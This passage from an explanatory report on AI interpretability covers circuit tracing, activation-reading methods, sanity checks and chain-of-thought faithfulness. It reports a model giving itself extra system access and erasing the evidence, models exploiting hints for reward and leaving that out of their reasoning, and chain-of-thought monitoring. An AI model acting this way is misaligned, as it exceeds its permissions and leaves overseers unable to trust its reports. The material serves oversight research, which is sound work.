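Even a perfect search would show only which locations in the model affect the output. For example, patching could show that layer 20 matters at the word "Dallas" without showing whether the activations there represent Texas, the South or the city itself.

### Building a readable substitute

Circuit tracing, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to show both which parts of a model contribute to an output and what those parts represent. Ameisen, Lindsey et al. (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and their colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

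Circuit tracing keeps the transformer's attention layers but replaces its neurons, which process each position separately, with features that people can read more easily. A sparse autoencoder can't replace the neurons, because it reconstructs activations at one point in the network without imitating the calculation that comes next. Circuit tracing therefore uses a variant of the transcoder, a tool that learns to predict a neuron layer's output from its input using only a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, had already used transcoders to trace circuits.

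In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer *k* = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ × activations entering layer *k*)

predicted output of layer *m* = sum over all layers *k* up to *m* of (*D*ₖₘ × features at layer *k*)

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

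The substitute only approximates the original model. A substitute for a smaller test model with 18 layers chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test was harder than average because it left out tokens that the original had predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. For Haiku, the substitute's error in predicting the outputs of the neuron layers was 21.7 per cent on the researchers' normalised scale.

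To study one prompt, the researchers correct for these gaps. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the predicted one. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, from the original run and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the substitute works the same way as the original.

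Holding attention fixed simplifies the arithmetic. Each feature's input becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. The attribution graph is a diagram with an arrow for each of these contributions. Nobody can tell what an error term represents, and no arrows lead into it, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

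Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program prunes the graph, keeping the parts that most influence the output, directly or through other parts. The table shows how pruning changed the graph for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts comes from readable parts that are still in the graph.

| Parts kept | Completeness |
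|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

People then label the features and group those with similar roles. They do this partly by hand because none of the automatic grouping methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough. The result is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

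### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

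When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the prompt about Oakland to find the features for California, then put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas run, and the model answered "Sacramento".

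This meets this report's definition of an explanation because it shows why the model answered "Austin" and what would have changed its answer. Shapley values could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model had represented Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The diagram is still a simplification. For instance, one feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas, which the group's label doesn't show.

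Some of the steps that explain a word happen long before the model writes it. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. That line normally ended in "rabbit", but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for that word, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their substitute misses some of the plans.

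### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph had two main parallel routes. One used approximate sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The final layers combined the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

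The features that combined a 6 and a 9 worked like an entry in a memorised addition table. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the last-digit route failed but the approximate route kept working, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph predicted which route would fail, but not the exact wrong answers.

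When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as people learn to do at school. But they traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same parallel routes. They attribute the mismatch to training, which didn't require the model's description of addition to match its method. The model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its way of adding because this helped it get the right answers.

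The network described earlier that added on a circle performed only one task, but Haiku's addition features are also active in texts that contain no sums. In one list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the right year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. Explaining one output can therefore reveal a step that the model also uses elsewhere.

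Addition is also an unusually easy case, because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they first labelled features by reading texts that activated them, they made many mistakes. For example, they thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of request a model refuses.

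### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the steps the model took. They could usually understand a graph's overall picture after one or two hours, but testing that understanding took longer. Anthropic similarly estimates a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, but a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers.

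The most serious gap is in explaining attention. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The induction heads described above attend to that word because it came after "Aunt". The graph can't show this because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. In another example, the model correctly chooses option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

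Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. In one example, a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. So the researchers could see that features for refusing were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Sometimes the explanation depends on a feature being inactive, but the graph shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

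These limits matter most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem, this would be only weak evidence that the model had none, because they could easily have missed one.

Outsiders can now make such graphs. Anthropic released tools for open-weight models in May 2025, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work. The software calculates the graph, but someone still has to interpret it.

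### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens is a newer method that turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words, without training a substitute. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises that paper for general readers.

The researchers ran 1,000 prompts and calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The average of these effects is a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens multiplies an activation *h* by this table and then by the network's readout, *U*:

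word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

Because *J* is an average over many texts, the top words are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not it says them in this text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", and the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6.

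When the test was repeated on 50 prompts with a known intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" might already include some of "8", so the swap would change the answer directly.

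Words from the lens never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but that part seems to matter a great deal for this kind of reasoning. In 90 prompts, the researchers split the model's representation of the intermediate concept into the part that the lens can describe and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the first part fixed, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to 6 per cent.

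Other tasks don't depend on these words. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with different instructions, and each time replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
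| Continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it did) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists for every type of task, but it did not explain why the model continued in Spanish. Someone who read only the lists would probably conclude that it did. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, though there are extensions for these. Its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

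### Turning activations into sentences

Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a written question about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and can then ask, for instance, what instructions the other model received. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model reversed an earlier step, but acknowledges that they still often give made-up answers. Oracles can also fail to report particular concepts after fine-tuning, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

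An oracle is hard to train because researchers usually don't know the right description of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known descriptions by training two models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both models when the recovered activation is close to the original. A text that leaves out important information makes recovery harder, but the reward doesn't require every sentence in the text to be true.

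Anthropic has used these autoencoders to check its own models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two cases from Anthropic's reports. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoder's texts suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. In the other case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence, which the texts described as an attempt to avoid detection. Such texts give investigators leads they couldn't get from the model's answers, but unlike a circuit, they don't trace the steps that produced the action.

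Mossing works at Anthropic, and Bazzani did the research in its fellowship programme. They report that the texts often contain false claims, and that covering every token of a long conversation takes too much computation. A short extra stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the texts substantially more accurate. Training for longer on recovery alone didn't help in the same way. The recovered activations improved, but some useful information, such as the method behind an answer to a maths problem, appeared less often in the texts.

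One of their tests was whether the autoencoder's text could be used to identify the cause of an answer. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square from it to see whether the answer changed. Another model then had to tell from the autoencoder's text alone whether the square had caused the mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the method helped much.

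Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods for reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the written conversation alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The Spanish passage also suggests this, since the word was there in every task and only the swap showed which answers depended on it.

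## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a trained network to compare a proposed explanation against. Instead, they check whether it is faithful, complete, as small as possible, and able to predict new cases.

Explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 can be judged by whether they are faithful, complete, short enough to be useful and able to predict the effects of changing the model's features. The model's claim that it had carried the 1 was unfaithful because it didn't match the model's computation. An account of only the last-digit route would be faithful but incomplete, since it leaves out the route that estimated the size of the sum. A list of every multiplication would be faithful and complete but far too long to be useful. The account with both routes is faithful, complete and short enough to be useful,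 and it predicted which route would fail when the researchers suppressed certain features.

These goals can conflict. Pruning made the graphs by Ameisen and colleagues easier to read but less complete. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes using "explanatory virtues" such as simplicity to choose between explanations of a network. But first we need to know that an explanation is about something the network learned.

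### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The scanner measured thousands of spots, so some matched them by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar weakness, because they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

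Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found this problem in saliency maps, heat maps that are meant to show which pixels mattered to a network. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, starting from the output, and made the maps again after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

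Maps of plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map of a bird even when all the weights were random. With Integrated Gradients, which multiplies averaged gradients by the pixel values, the bird's outline stayed visible after several steps of randomization, so the change was easy to miss at a glance. But which pixels counted for or against the label soon bore no relation to the original map.

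In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, matching them on over 95 per cent of the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a neural network.

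*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. If a photograph shows only a bird, there is little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a different map for a network with random weights. So failing the test doesn't make a method useless, but a sensible-looking map is still weak evidence of faithfulness.

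Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature.

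In the largest model, labels for the random copies did about as well as labels for the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest model. One likely reason is that even a random network gives the word "cat" a recognisable pattern, so an autoencoder can find a "cat" feature even though the network has learned nothing about cats. In a control where each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

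The scores didn't reflect one difference between the features. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the features in later layers responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that good label scores aren't enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned, but given this difference, they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether these tools beat random baselines.

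### How much better than random?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, then calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers used 100 random copies each time they tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas trained to read a property from a network's activations. BERT is an older language model from Google.

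| What the probe had to read | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | better at every layer | not significantly better at any layer |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | better | significantly better only at the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | better even before the first layer | significantly better by the final layers |

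A random network can do well here because the text already contains much of the answer. The network gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, and the probe can learn from labelled reviews which of them indicates praise. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but the result for film reviews means that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that BERT's layers computed it.

The test with places shows how to separate the two. The numbers that Pythia first assigns to each token, before any layer has processed them, explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. After they passed through random layers, the figure was about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. So Pythia's later layers add something to its representation of geography, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would greatly overestimate how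 much.

### Several explanations that fit

Even an explanation that clearly beats random networks may not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

If we delete B, the network still gives the right output for both inputs, so A seems to explain its behaviour. Deleting A instead gives the same result, so B seems to explain it just as well. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. We have to change A and B directly to find out more. For example, if the input is 0 and we force A to be 1, the output becomes 1, but someone who thought only B mattered would have predicted 0.

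| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 when the input is 0 | B forced to 1 when the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | right | right | wrong |
| Only B matters | right | wrong | right |
| Both matter | right | right | right |

Here the smallest explanations that fitted the ordinary inputs were incomplete. Deleting one unit at a time could have misled us in the opposite way. Deleting only A or only B doesn't change the output, so we might have concluded that neither mattered. Researchers have seen a similar effect in language models, where other parts can compensate for a deleted one.

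The Clock and Pizza networks learned different algorithms for the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through possible explanations of toy networks and found many incompatible ones even for a single network. Many incompatible circuits remained when they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal, and random networks had such explanations too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses this problem at length.

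Interventions rule out some candidate explanations but don't always leave just one. In a network with two hidden units, we know which changes to try. In a large network, two routes might produce the same result for some inputs but not others, and nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish them. Researchers also have to decide which activations correspond to each step of an explanation. If they allow complicated enough correspondences, an explanation can pass intervention tests without describing what the network does.

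When several explanations of a network fit the evidence, it is more honest to report them all than to pick one. Some researchers believe that a network carries out one true algorithm, which they are trying to discover. They could be right, but they would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Limits on scores for inputs

Mathematical proofs also set limits on some kinds of explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each input a score, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are "complete" in a narrower sense than the one above, meaning only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. They are also "linear", meaning that if the inputs don't interact, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

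Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's income. It gives 0 points for no income, which is the baseline, and 10 points for £40,000. A complete method has to give this income a score of 10. But the points might rise steadily with income, or they might reach 15 at £30,000 and then fall to 10 at £40,000. The score is the same in both cases, although earning slightly more would raise the applicant's points in the first case and lower them in the second.

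Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a class of models as rich as neural networks, users of such scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at two common tasks: telling whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output, and telling whether small changes to the input affect the output at all. This is because the scores are misleading for some models in the class, so a user who knows more about her model, for example that it is linear, can do better. The researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

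People do rely on such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a clinical trial's result.

In the loan applicant's case, a better method is to change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this direct approach can beat many methods that are more complex, once someone has stated exactly what they want to know.

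*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related, computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the inputs are correlated. For example, if a bank's applicants with higher incomes also tend to have more savings, one model might rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on savings. If retraining replaces the first model with the second, a faithful ranking has to change.

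### How hard is it to find an explanation?

We can easily test a particular change to the input by running the model again, but finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision can be much harder. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, there are over a million billion combinations to consider.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer three such questions about different types of model. They imagine a journal that uses a program to reject papers. An author might ask what smallest change would get her paper accepted, which facts were enough to guarantee rejection (such as a length over ten pages and a font below 11 points), or what share of papers with certain features the program accepts.

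In the table, "quick" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the model. "Hard" means no known method is quick for every model of that type, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | quick | harder still |
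| What share of cases with these facts would be accepted? | quick | hard | hard |

Neural networks are the hardest to explain overall, as people would expect. But one question is hard even for decision trees, the standard example of a transparent model, so a model that is easy to read can still be hard to explain in at least one way. Linear models also have a hard question, but there is a quick way to approximate the answer well for them, and probably none for neural networks.

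Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this kind of analysis to the search for circuits. They too found that basic questions can be hard, even though researchers can observe and change every part of a network.

All these results are about the worst case. If the usual assumptions of computer science hold, no program can quickly find the smallest explanation for every possible network, but the search may still be quick for a particular one. The exclusive-or network has only four rows to check, and training may give larger networks a structure that makes the search easier. A program might also quickly find a small and useful circuit without being able to prove that no smaller one exists.

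Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a finer analysis would identify what makes networks hard to explain in practice. They also don't claim to have defined interpretability, which depends on people as well as computing time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. That is still a reasonable aim if the guarantees cover particular networks or a limited range of inputs.

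For safety, the worst case matters more, because someone may have designed the network to be hard to inspect. Even with full access to a network, an inspector can't always find deliberately planted behaviour in a practical amount of time.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also test their methods on questions whose answers they already know. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) compares methods on two tasks: finding the parts of a model that carry out a computation, and finding the activations that represent a particular step in it. On the second task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the unprocessed activations.

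In a blind audit, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a language model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only prompt the model didn't. This is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence about any one method, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the activations.

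Nobody can pass an audit with an explanation that merely sounds good. But a model with one planted objective may be easier to investigate than one that picked up an unwanted habit by accident, and auditors normally don't know whether there is anything to find.

Another way to judge a method is to compare it with a simpler tool on a practical task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and made research on them a lower priority. Shone and Dunlap later found, similarly, that neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can detect only what someone has already thought to look for. Researchers might still use an autoencoder to get ideas about what to look for, even if they then use a probe to detect it.

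### Making explanations easier to refute

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what they want to explain, for which inputs, and what would count as a good answer. There may be no single correct explanation of a whole network, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once someone has chosen the question, the form of the answer and the way to score it, an explanation's score depends on the network, not on the researcher's taste.

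Suppose a researcher claims that a group of neurons makes a model refuse dangerous requests. She could suppress the neurons to see whether the refusals stop, and activate them during harmless requests to see whether refusals start. She could repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights, and on the real model with shuffled labels. She could also try new prompts and rerun her method with other random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features, so a feature that appears in only one run deserves some suspicion.

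Most of these checks are practical even for large models. Shuffling labels or randomising part of a network doesn't require retraining the language model, and researchers can reuse saved activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but a researcher who finds an intriguing feature this way still has to test it before claiming to have an explanation.

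*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies. This is its reply to some researchers who think that better methods will solve these problems without so much attention to statistics.

Others would judge an explanation only by whether it is useful. That is reasonable if the explanation only has to work as a tool, but a test of usefulness also needs a control. If features from a random network detected harmful requests as well as features from the trained one, the detector might still be worth using, but its success wouldn't show that anyone had understood the trained model.

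## Can a model explain its own answers?

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer simply ask it. The model then writes an explanation, but training doesn't normally require the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer. This is how Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, then write that it had carried it.

A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is more promising than an explanation written afterwards because the model takes it as input when it produces the answer. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". If someone changes 340 to 350 before the model continues, the answer will probably change from 408 to 418.

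The chain of thought can still leave a lot out. A large model does billions of operations for each token, and only the token appears in the text. A remark in the prompt can influence every token in the chain of thought without being mentioned there.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test for such omissions by adding cues to prompts that could influence a model's answer. Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using one.

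In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often to earn reward without solving the problem, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

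Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the score was:

acknowledgement rate = answers that switched to the hinted option and credited the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

Of the 10,276 answers that switched, 69.7 per cent came with a chain of thought that credited the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights made little difference. Two models with 32 billion weights each, the fully open OLMo 3.1 and Alibaba's QwQ, had rates of 81.0 and 56.3 per cent.

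DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the test for acknowledgement was broader. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that the rate depends on the test. For the same answers, a search for set phrases gave 74.4 per cent, that search combined with three AI judges gave 82.6 per cent, and a single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 per cent.

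| Hint | Chain of thought mentions it (phrase search) | Chain of thought gives it as a reason (stricter judge) |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| A data label marks B as correct | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 87.7% | 79.4% |

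A chain of thought might contain the professor's view and a plan to check it, followed by an argument for B on other grounds. The two tests disagree on this case because the hint is mentioned but not given as a reason. The choice of test can also change model rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the combined method and seventh with the stricter judge.

Some of the switches to the hinted option may also have happened by chance, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, through a hosted service that may not repeat its answers exactly. In those cases, a chain of thought that didn't give the hint as a reason was correct.

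### What the final answer leaves out

Users often see only the final answer, which mentions hints far less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8 per cent, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer did.

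Young's suggestion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked for exactly one option and a short answer wouldn't normally include an explanation of where it came from. Still, anyone who reads only the answers will miss most of these influences. Even professional testers don't always see more than the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

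Chains of thought can also mislead without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions that reached an answer through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the bad step in all 13 of its own confirmed cases. The researchers took this as a sign that strong models are aware of such errors. But across the 69 questions, it also wrongly flagged 40 of its other solutions, which weakens the evidence for awareness.

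### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that incompleteness is mistaken for unfaithfulness in hint experiments. Any short account of a long computation must leave something out, and a chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe some of the real reasoning.

They tested this by mixing questions and chains of thought from different runs. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

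| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| without the hint | written without the hint | 10% |
| with the hint | written without the hint | 30% |
| without the hint | written with the hint | 45% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 20 points, which is the hint's direct effect. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises it by 35 points, which is the indirect effect that passes through the text.

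For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the text didn't acknowledge the hint. When the hint was a data label that gave the answer away, most of the effect was usually direct. The model they used to detect acknowledgements found only 31 per cent of them, so some of the texts classed as not acknowledging the hint probably did mention it.

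They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. With 16 attempts per question, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90 per cent of questions, while the other two small models stayed below 50 per cent. This suggests that some omissions depend on which chain of thought the model happens to write, but it doesn't help a user who sees only one.

These results are good evidence that the text affects the answer, but a text can help cause an answer without explaining it. If the professor's remark leads the model to write a one-sided case for B, and that case makes B more likely, a reader of the text still wouldn't learn that the model might have answered differently without the remark.

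### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A chain of thought should reveal more when the task is too hard to do without one. In a standard transformer, the calculation for each token goes through the layers once, from first to last. A result that appears only in the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in the text.

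In hint experiments, a model can copy a professor's answer without working through intermediate steps. This makes the hint's influence especially easy to leave out of an explanation, so the results may not apply to a long proof or a complicated plan.

OpenAI's tests provide some evidence for this argument. A second model, the monitor, tried to work out what the first model had done from its chain of thought, and generally did better when the chain was longer. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the model doesn't seem able to conceal reasoning that a task requires it to write out.

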